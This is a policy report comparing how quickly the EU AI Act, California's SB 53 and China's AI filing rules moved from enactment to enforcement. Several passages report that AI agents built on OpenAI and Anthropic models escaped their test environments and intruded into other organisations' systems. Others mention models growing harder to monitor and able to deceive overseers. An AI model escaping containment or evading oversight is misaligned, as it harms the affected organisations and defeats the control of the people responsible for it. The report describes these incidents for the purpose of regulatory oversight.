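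The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, its main scientific post, was announced only three days before the enforcement date, almost 24 months after the Act entered into force. The press release that announced the start of enforcement also named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer science professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, to the role. The adviser's work includes model testing and evaluation, and someone so newly appointed can have had little part in preparing for either.

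### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after they began, when it sent formal information requests to GPAI providers. According to Mätzler, each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

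Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a simple request, the Commission must send a second, stricter one before it can fine the company for not answering, which gives a reluctant provider some extra time.

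Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. In September, Regnier said the requests had gone mainly to companies with no informal contact with the AI Office (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it meant that the companies with the most capable models, which talk to the AI Office regularly, were the least likely to get a formal request in the first round. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

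Both companies received requests in the autumn. Over the summer, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. The Commission demanded information from the two companies by 9 October, according to the dpa-AFX news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026), and Virkkunen confirmed the requests in Dublin on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. If that is right, staff had assessed those documents before asking for more, which is one of the few public signs of a review by the AI Office.

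In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. 黃 reports that Regnier would not disclose the number of incidents but said on 25 November that both companies had answered both rounds of questions, the second only the day before.

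On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission says it has sent only information requests and is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, these requests are the only enforcement steps against GPAI providers on the public record. The Commission has announced no model evaluation under the Act, opened no proceedings, found no breach and imposed no fine.

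ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Officials had sought this kind of access in the spring, and it came within six weeks of the enforcement date. Nothing public shows that the Commission compelled it, so it is not an example of the AI Office using its power to evaluate models. The companies may have agreed more readily because they knew the Commission could now require it.

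A legal dispute could slow any case about the summer's incidents, because the Act exempts research, testing and development, and the agents escaped during tests. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model has escaped and affected the EU market. The official added that Hugging Face has customers in the EU. 黃 reports both views. Stanciuc mentions that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly. The case would then be about what the company should have foreseen rather than what the agents did during a test.

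If the Commission opens proceedings, a fine will still take a while. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months and others later, but none of these cases ended in a fine in the first year, although the team enforcing that law had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law. At a similar pace, a case opened in January 2027 would be unlikely to produce a fine before 2028.

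In an emergency the Commission can act sooner. The implementing act allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. Regnier reminded providers in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. A report could therefore lead to action within days if officials understood it and were confident enough to act. The Commission has announced no such measures.

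### The Digital Omnibus

Other parts of the AI Act have been delayed much longer. The duties on high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Commission's powers over GPAI providers. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as machinery or medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

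Late standards were a main reason. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline, when the rest were still under development, according to the European Parliament. National governments were also late. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervision was 2 August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, citing a European Parliament briefing).

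The European Parliament adopted its position on the postponement on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026). Final adoption followed on 8 July and publication on 24 July, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August. With that deadline pressing, EU legislators amended the Act about eight months after the proposal, whereas passing it had taken three years.

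The Omnibus did not change the GPAI enforcement date, as WSGR Data Advisor and Christoph both state. That date probably held for two reasons. The GPAI rules could start without formal standards because the Code of Practice already existed, whereas the high-risk rules had no such substitute. GPAI supervision also needed only one authority, which the Commission had set up in 2024, while the high-risk rules depend on authorities in 27 member states. The law's dates slipped where the work depended on outside standards bodies and national governments, and held where the Commission controlled most of the preparation, but a single law is weak evidence for a general rule.

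The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. As with GPAI models, the powers came before the detailed procedures. The Commission opened a four-week consultation on draft procedural rules on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Rijo reports that the draft covers access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines.

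### How long the delay has been

The application date came 12 months after the Act entered into force, the enforcement date after 24 months, and the first formal information request after almost 25 months. The first publicly dated evidence that staff had reviewed companies' submissions and found them inadequate came in October 2026, after 26 months. Staff may well have reviewed submissions earlier in the confidential dialogues. By 6 December 2026, more than 28 months after entry into force, no decision ordering a developer to change anything had become public.

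The statute accounts for most of this time, because legislators wrote the 12- and 24-month periods into the Act and the AI Office could not have brought the powers forward. It is less certain whether the AI Office could have used them earlier. The Code appeared 23 days before the duties applied, the Commission adopted the implementing act 13 days before the powers began, and it announced its scientific adviser three days before. These dates are equally consistent with preparations that needed all the available time and with officials working to the deadline. The implementing act suggests some slack, since the Commission adopted it less than eight months after a December 2025 report that it was being drafted, and officials could presumably have started sooner. Staffing suggests the opposite, because a team still waiting for 38 posts in 2027 would have been even smaller at an earlier date.

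The four months since the enforcement date are a different kind of delay, because the AI Office now has its powers and is spending the time sending questions, waiting for answers and assessing them. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and by early December the AI Office was in the middle of that period. The hypothetical law at the start of the milestone comparison reached its first decision in month 22, but by that month of the AI Act, June 2026, the Commission had not yet adopted the rules under which it could fine a GPAI provider.

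## California's SB 53: three months from signature to application

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers had 94 days to prepare, about a quarter of the time that the EU gave GPAI providers. The EU's duties applied for a year before its penalties did, but in California the Attorney General could, from the first day, sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it failed to send a required report. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this penalty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes business groups that wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a fine, but the law contains no such grace period.

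Legislators had also moved quickly. The governor's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that SB 53 would become a transparency law based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill 82 days later. The Legislature could build on SB 1047, which it had passed the year before.

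The legislative calendar set the 94 days between SB 53's signature and its application. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it as a non-urgency bill, so it took effect at the usual time, the following January. If Newsom had signed it a week later, the gap would have been a week shorter. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an agency needs to prepare.

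### Why the duties could start so soon

SB 53's section on incident reports, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, sets the deadlines, the contents of a report and Cal OES's tasks, so the duties could begin without regulations. The section lets Cal OES adopt regulations only to recognise a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rule instead.

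California also had fewer procedures to write than the EU because it gave its agency fewer powers. The section on incident reports does not authorize Cal OES to demand more documents, question a developer or test a model. The Attorney General can seek documents in an investigation or a lawsuit, but a Cal OES official who finds an incident report unclear has to rely on the developer's cooperation.

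Removing the Attorney General's power to issue regulations probably did less to make the law apply sooner. The July 2025 version of the bill allowed but did not require the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer, so the duties could still have begun in January with the definition already in the bill. The removal did give companies certainty about who was covered, but it may also make the law slower to adapt. The California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the key definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the Legislature can adopt them. On the usual schedule, changes passed in 2027 would apply more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53.

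The choice of an existing agency mattered more. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, adopt regulations and set auditing standards, but the state would first have had to appoint the board. SB 53 gave the reports to Cal OES, whose California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) had been handling cyber threats since 2018. The bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General until it was amended on 5 September 2025, so Cal OES was added only 118 days before the application date.

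The same amendments gave Cal OES a second task. The July version would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the September version required them to send Cal OES a confidential summary instead. Developers could have published the assessments on their own websites, whereas confidential summaries need a secure channel and someone to control who reads them.

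Companies could also prepare quickly because they write their own safety rules. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators, but lets the company decide the content. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. For such companies, much of the work was checking existing documents against the statute, whereas EU providers had to wait for the Code of Practice.

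Large developers write their own frameworks, but these still have legal force because the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own. However, officials will find the frameworks hard to compare, because two companies can set different thresholds for the same danger, test for it differently and both comply.

### How the reporting portal works

Cal-CSIC receives the reports through a secure website. Cal OES's public page for the site, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the clause on internal-use risk summaries and refers readers to the bill.

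| Report | Who sends it | To whom | Deadline | Must Cal OES review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery | Yes |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | Any frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | Not applicable |
| Incident noticed by an outsider | Any member of the public | Cal OES | None | No |
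| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | No |

The incident form covers only a few basic facts, but business groups objected that a company may not know everything within 15 days. The law partly addresses this objection by allowing a developer that learns more to file an amended report. The developer does not have to, so Cal OES may get only a thin first report. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

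Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most urgent incidents, because the developer decides which authority is appropriate for the 24-hour warning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES, and that the developer then still has 15 days to file its report. Unless the police pass on the warning, Cal OES could learn of a deadly threat two weeks after the police. The New York bill that the committee compared with SB 53 has a shorter limit of 72 hours.

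The law requires officials to review developers' incident reports but sets no deadline for doing so.

The internal-use risk summaries have no common due date, because a developer can set its own schedule, including a later first date, by informing Cal OES in writing. For a company that counted three months from 1 January 2026, the first summary would have been due around 1 April, 184 days after Newsom signed the law.

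The portal's opening date is not public. The portal page doesn't list it, and a Cal OES official told legislators on 10 August 2026 only that the portal had opened since the law passed. In March 2026, legislators considered the agency's request for money to establish the two reporting mechanisms. The portal may have been unfinished then, or the request may simply have repeated the statute's wording.

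#### Who can see the reports

SB 53 requires Cal OES to protect reports about internal use from unauthorised access and to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Business groups had warned that criminals and foreign adversaries would try to obtain the reports. The worry is reasonable, since an account of how an unreleased model might cause a catastrophe could also reveal where the company's defences are weak. But restricting access also makes it less likely that someone with the expertise to spot a problem will read the report.

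Cal OES may also find it difficult to share the internal-use risk summaries with outsiders. The agency and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. They may do the same with whistleblower reports from employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The clause that allows this sharing does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could ask specialists at a federal laboratory to assess one.

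Incident reports, summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. Cal OES will instead give the public an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, 459 days after signature. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of such reports, lists no filing yet.

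The annual report may contain little. It does not have to cover the internal-use risk summaries. SB 53 covers few companies, so if developers report only one or two incidents, Cal OES may have to omit most of the details to keep the companies anonymous.

### Money and staff

Legislators had little time to learn what the work would cost. In August 2025 the Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated the cost of the July version, which would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General's Department of Justice. The department expected to need eight people and said it could not do the work without extra money. The September amendments moved the reports to Cal OES, but the initial floor analysis, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still used the department's old figures. A revised analysis with the same title replaced them with new estimates, including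 one for Cal OES.

Newsom asked for much less than that estimate in his 2026–27 budget. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March lists two posts for Cal OES and eight for the Department of Justice.

| Estimate or request | Version of the bill | Agency | Amount | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations analysis, August 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Department of Justice | About $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year | 8 |
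| First floor analysis | 5 September 2025 | Department of Justice | The same figures, repeated | 8 |
| Revised floor analysis | 5 September 2025 | Cal OES | Possibly low millions a year, plus one-time costs for the reporting system | Not given |
| Revised floor analysis | 5 September 2025 | Department of Justice | At least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires enforcement staff | Not given |
| Budget request, March 2026 | Signed law | Cal OES | $618,000 a year | 2 |
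| Budget request, March 2026 | Signed law | Department of Justice | $2.2 million in 2026–27, then $2.1 million a year | 8 |

The Department of Justice had originally wanted eight people to set up the reporting system, review incidents, investigate, publish reports and enforce the law. It no longer receives the incident reports but still asked for eight, while Cal OES asked for two to take over that work. The department's request may be justified, since it has other duties under SB 53, including whistleblower reports. Even so, the budget would give the department, which can sue over the reports, four times as many new staff as Cal OES, which reads them.

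The administration told the Senate committee that Cal OES's costs were missing from the earlier analysis because of the late amendments. That explanation fits the first floor analysis but not the revised one, and it does not explain why the request was lower than the revised estimate. For comparison, the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations.

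Two people may be enough to read everything Cal OES receives. If five companies each sent a summary every quarter, it would receive 20 a year. The readers' ability to understand the contents matters more than their number, and the budget agenda does not describe the skills the two posts require.

The money was also late, because California's fiscal year begins on 1 July. The requested funds could not arrive before 1 July 2026, 275 days after signature and six months after the duties began. Until then, Cal OES had to staff and fund the portal from its existing budget. Its acting director, Tina Curry, presented the agency's spending plans to senators at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters. The agenda listed SB 53 among the items the subcommittee did not plan to discuss, and staff recommended leaving both requests open. Newsom and legislative leaders announced a final budget agreement on 26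 June, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Even if that agreement kept both posts, Cal OES had little chance of using the new money to recruit and train anyone before legislators questioned the agency in August.

### What Cal OES still lacked in August 2026

Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, testified at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August 2026, 221 days after the duties began. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said the portal was open but Cal-CSIC, which is part of his division, was still establishing its standard operating procedures. Those procedures would give the state clear response options and bring in the right agencies when someone reported an extreme AI incident.

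SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports but doesn't specify what to do next. Without written procedures, officials would have had to decide during an incident who should check the technical claims, who should call the developer and which agencies to warn. Cal-CSIC could have borrowed from its procedures for ordinary cyberattacks, but Snow stressed that the summer's AI incidents were different because no human had directed the intrusions.

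Snow also said that, after those incidents, Cal-CSIC had briefed developers on their reporting duties and scheduled further meetings. He mentioned no earlier briefings. The large developers already knew about SB 53, and Anthropic had publicly supported it, but they could still have used guidance on unclear points, such as when the 15 days begin if staff piece an incident together over several weeks. A briefing before January could have settled such points before any company had to classify a real incident.

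Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had reached the portal. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the summer's incidents, which did not answer her question. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the companies had disclosed those incidents voluntarily and that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's. The dates of the first report and the first review, if there have been any, are not public. Snow also did not make clear whether any internal-use risk summaries had arrived.

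He did explain that the summaries would help Cal-CSIC identify patterns of risk that "threat actors may seek to exploit". A cybersecurity centre has good reason to look for attackers, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection valued the summaries for another reason. It pointed out that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, and it quoted the working group's warning that capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around oversight. An analyst searching a summary for weaknesses a hacker could use might miss signs that the model itself is dangerous. Snow's account of the summer's incidents suggests that his office had recognised this second kind of risk by August.

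Under a separate law, Cal-CSIC was also writing a playbook for sharing information about AI and cyber threats. On the morning of the hearing, Newsom announced a new AI cyber defence programme at the centre. Both projects could give its staff useful experience with AI, but they could also take time away from SB 53.

Cal OES may have finished its procedures since Snow spoke. That was more than five weeks before the executive order described in LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and about three months before the next steps described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

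### What took 94 days and what took longer

| Milestone | Date | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and penalties begin | 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| First internal-use risk summary due, if a developer counted three months from January | About 1 April 2026 | 184 |
| Earliest start of the requested funding for posts | 1 July 2026 | 275 |
| Portal opens | Not public; by 10 August 2026 | At most 315 |
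| Cal-CSIC briefs developers after the summer's incidents | Not public; by 10 August 2026 | At most 315 |
| Cal-CSIC completes its operating procedures | Not public; after 10 August 2026 | More than 315 |
| First incident report and first review | Not public | Unknown |
| First annual report on incidents due | 1 January 2027 | 459 |

Within 94 days of signature, California had placed developers under a legal duty backed by penalties. The statute did this without any preparation by Cal OES. The work that depended on officials either has no public completion date or continued well after January.

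One advantage of starting the duty first was that a large developer with a qualifying incident in February 2026 would have had to report it or risk a penalty. At that time, the EU could not yet fine a GPAI provider for failing to report. But Cal OES would have had to handle the report without the two posts it had requested and without finished procedures for responding.

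## China's filing system: rules in weeks, review case by case

China, like California, imposed a duty on AI companies before officials had decided how to handle their submissions. But in China, a generative AI service generally has to complete its filing before launch, so a slow review delays the launch.

The filing duties come from three rules. The recommendation-algorithm provisions cover software that selects or ranks what people see online or assigns work to people such as delivery drivers. The deep-synthesis provisions cover software that generates or edits text, speech, images or video. The interim measures on generative AI cover chatbots and similar services offered to the public in mainland China.

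### From promulgation to the first lists

| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promulgation | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
| Text made public | 4 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 13 July 2023 |
| Application date | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| First national list of filings | 12 August 2022 | 20 June 2023 | 2 April 2024 |
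| Promulgation to application | 60 days | 46 days | 36 days |
| Application to first list | 164 days | 161 days | 231 days |
| Promulgation to first list | 224 days | 207 days | 267 days |

The dates when the rules were issued and took effect come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's official texts: *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2022) on recommendation algorithms, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) on deep synthesis and *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) on generative AI.

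Companies had less notice than these dates suggest, because the CAC published each text days after the date on the order. English copies of its web pages show a gap of four days for *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) and 16 days for *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022). Air University, a US Air Force institution, dates the release of the interim measures to 13 July 2023, three days after promulgation. Companies therefore had 56, 30 and 33 days with the final texts before they took effect.

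The CAC had published drafts first, however. It released the recommendation provisions for comment on 27 August 2021 (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021) and the deep-synthesis provisions in January 2022 (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022). The draft on generative AI came out in April 2023 and the final text only three months later (解 and 赵, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023). Even that short consultation changed the substance. The draft required training data and model outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final text instead calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

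The first lists are a poor guide to when the CAC made its first decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* records 30 recommendation algorithms on the August 2022 list, and Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) counts 41 entries on the first deep-synthesis list. DataGuidance's *China* dates the national list of generative AI services to 2 April 2024, but chatbots had been open to the public for seven months by then. Baidu, Baichuan and Zhipu AI launched theirs on 31 August 2023, according to DW's *China* (2023), and TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) reports that the companies in this first group had official approval. The first known approvals of generative AI services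 therefore came at most 52 days after promulgation.

### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

China now has three filing procedures for AI, and they differ greatly in how much officials learn from them. Writers on Chinese AI policy often refer to them as "the registry," as if they were one procedure.

Algorithm filing began with the recommendation provisions. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must enter its details in an online system within ten working days of starting the service. The entry includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for the public. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to accept the filing if the papers are complete, or to refuse it and explain why if they are not. On paper, algorithm filing is a check for completeness that can follow the launch. The deep-synthesis provisions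 extended the filing requirement to companies that supply the technology to other businesses.

The interim measures on generative AI refer to this procedure and also require a security assessment. They do not mention approval before launch, but officials built a second, much harder procedure, the service filing, alongside the old one. The fullest English account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which draws on official documents and on interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described algorithm filing as largely a formality, whereas the service filing involves repeated tests of the model. One explained the missing legal basis by saying, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

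Registration is the lightest procedure. It covers products that call a model someone else has already filed, such as a travel app that answers questions through a filed chatbot. Local offices handle it without sending the case to the national CAC.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation and deep-synthesis algorithms | Generative AI services open to the public | Products that use a model already filed |
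| Timing | Within ten working days after launch, under the text | Before launch, in practice | Through the local office |
| Who decides | National or provincial CAC | National CAC, after provincial review | Local CAC office |
| Officials examine | Whether the papers are complete | Documents and the model's behaviour | Use of a filed model |
| Scale | 487 deep-synthesis algorithms in one 2024 batch | 1,245 services by 31 October 2026 | 955 products by 31 October 2026 |

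The 2024 batch figure is from Feng (2024), *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, and the two October totals are from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*. Adding the columns would count some products more than once, because a company with a chatbot typically completes an algorithm filing and then a service filing. Baidu has two algorithm filings for its ERNIE model, one for its own app and website and one for the version it sells to businesses.

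### How a service filing proceeds

1. Self-assessment. The company writes a security report and attaches its user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
2. Internal testing. The company runs the questions through its model and documents the results.
3. Provincial review. The company gives the provincial office test accounts so that officials can try the model. If they object to its answers, the company adjusts the model and submits it again.
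4. National review. The provincial office forwards the case to the national CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.
5. Publication. Provincial offices announce new filings as they come, and the national CAC publishes them in periodic lists with the model's name, the company, its location and a filing number. The company must then display the model's name and number in its product.

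Bit Wise's sources disagreed about the provincial review. Some thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought they only passed on the documents. Practice may differ between provinces. Several lawyers said the CAC had hired outside organisations to do the testing. The sources also disagreed about whether a company starts the process itself or waits for the CAC to request it. The rules were changing so often in 2024 that two companies filing a few months apart could have had different experiences.

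The test accounts matter more than the paperwork because they let officials check a company's claims about its product without relying on the company's description. Chinese officials were trying out chatbots before their public release by the spring of 2024 at the latest, when the lawyers described the practice. The EU's AI Office had to wait until August 2026 for the power to demand access to a model, and California's law gives Cal OES no such power.

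### The tests came after the duty

A company that filed in August 2023 had no published standard for how many test questions to ask or how many acceptable answers it needed. China's national cybersecurity standards committee circulated a draft that October and issued the final document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024, 198 days after the interim measures took effect. Shanghai's regulator published its filing procedure on 30 April, 259 days after the measures took effect (Mok, 2024, *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

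TC260-003 lists 31 categories of risk and sets numerical thresholds for the company's self-assessment:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software or keywords | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
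| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last threshold stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass the test for general answers. Tests of this size can catch common faults, such as rude or politically forbidden answers, but are much less likely to catch rare and serious ones. If a model gave a dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 comparable questions, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including such a question, and a single dangerous answer would not make the model fail.

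The committee's work became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which appeared on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025, 809 days (more than 26 months) after the filing duty did. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, as "GB/T" indicates, but a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to follow it.

The national standard appeared more than 21 months after China issued the interim measures and took effect after almost 28, compared with the EU's 24 months from enactment to enforcement. The Chinese system could operate in the meantime because officials could negotiate with each company about its model. This was quick for the regulator but gave companies little certainty. It also makes the early approvals hard to compare, because there is no public record of what each model had to achieve.

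### How long a filing takes, and who reviews it

The 30-working-day limit applies to algorithm filing. The interim measures set no separate limit for the tests in a service filing, and the CAC's lists do not give submission dates, so outsiders cannot calculate a typical duration. The first approvals came within 52 days after the measures were issued, but those companies may have been talking to officials well before then. Baidu already had a large language model on the deep-synthesis list of June 2023.

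Later cases are no clearer. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services built into phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed their filings (张, 2026, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*). The announcement did not include the date Apple applied, so it is impossible to tell how much of Apple's wait was review and how much was its own preparation.

The CAC also publishes only successful filings. According to Bit Wise, the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 large models in China in May 2024, of which around 45% had completed the process. The others had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, though some could spend a long time doing so. An average waiting time based on published filings would therefore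 be too short, because it would leave out the companies still waiting.

The number of filings is much better documented.

| Period | New service filings | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024 from a CAC report, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The pace rose sharply during 2026. The CAC completed 48 filings in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) and 72 in March and April (Digital Policy Alert's next entry). It then completed 120 in May and June (Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026),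 124 in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), and 133 in September and October, or about three every working day.

The number of people who do this work is not public. The workload is uneven, with Beijing alone accounting for about 30% of filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller number of high-risk models. The rise of registration, the lighter route, has had a similar effect, whether or not officials intended this. In 2025, local offices registered 330 products while the national CAC completed 446 service filings. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 products and the CAC completed 133 filings, which raised registration's share of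 new entries from 43% to 63%.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers have the right expertise. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) cites a report of a meeting where employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The anecdote predates ChatGPT and concerns recommendation algorithms, and the CAC has since had several years of practice and help from outside testers. But the report is still one of the few pieces of public evidence on how well the regulator understands what companies submit.

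### Why the system started so quickly

The CAC was already China's internet regulator, with provincial offices and long experience of supervising online platforms. It could issue the rules jointly with other ministries, without a vote in the legislature. It also kept each rule narrow. In the article that Briefly summarises, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes China's approach as targeting particular kinds of algorithm and building up standards step by step.

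Each new rule could reuse what earlier ones had created. The CAC built an online filing system for recommendation algorithms in 2022, and the deep-synthesis provisions and the interim measures directed providers to the same system. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how this registry became central to China's AI governance. For the more demanding review of generative AI, officials at first used a 2018 security assessment for new technologies. The rules' lead times shrank from 60 days to 46 to 36, which fits this explanation, though three cases cannot prove it.

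Reuse explains how China could open a filing system quickly, but it explains less well how the CAC could supervise chatbots before it had test thresholds or a settled procedure. Approval before launch was probably more important for that. In the EU and California, a model can already be in use while officials are still preparing, and they have no usable reports about it until they finish. In China, a company generally has to complete its filing before it can launch, so slow preparation by the regulator delays the company's sales rather than the regulator's first look at the product.

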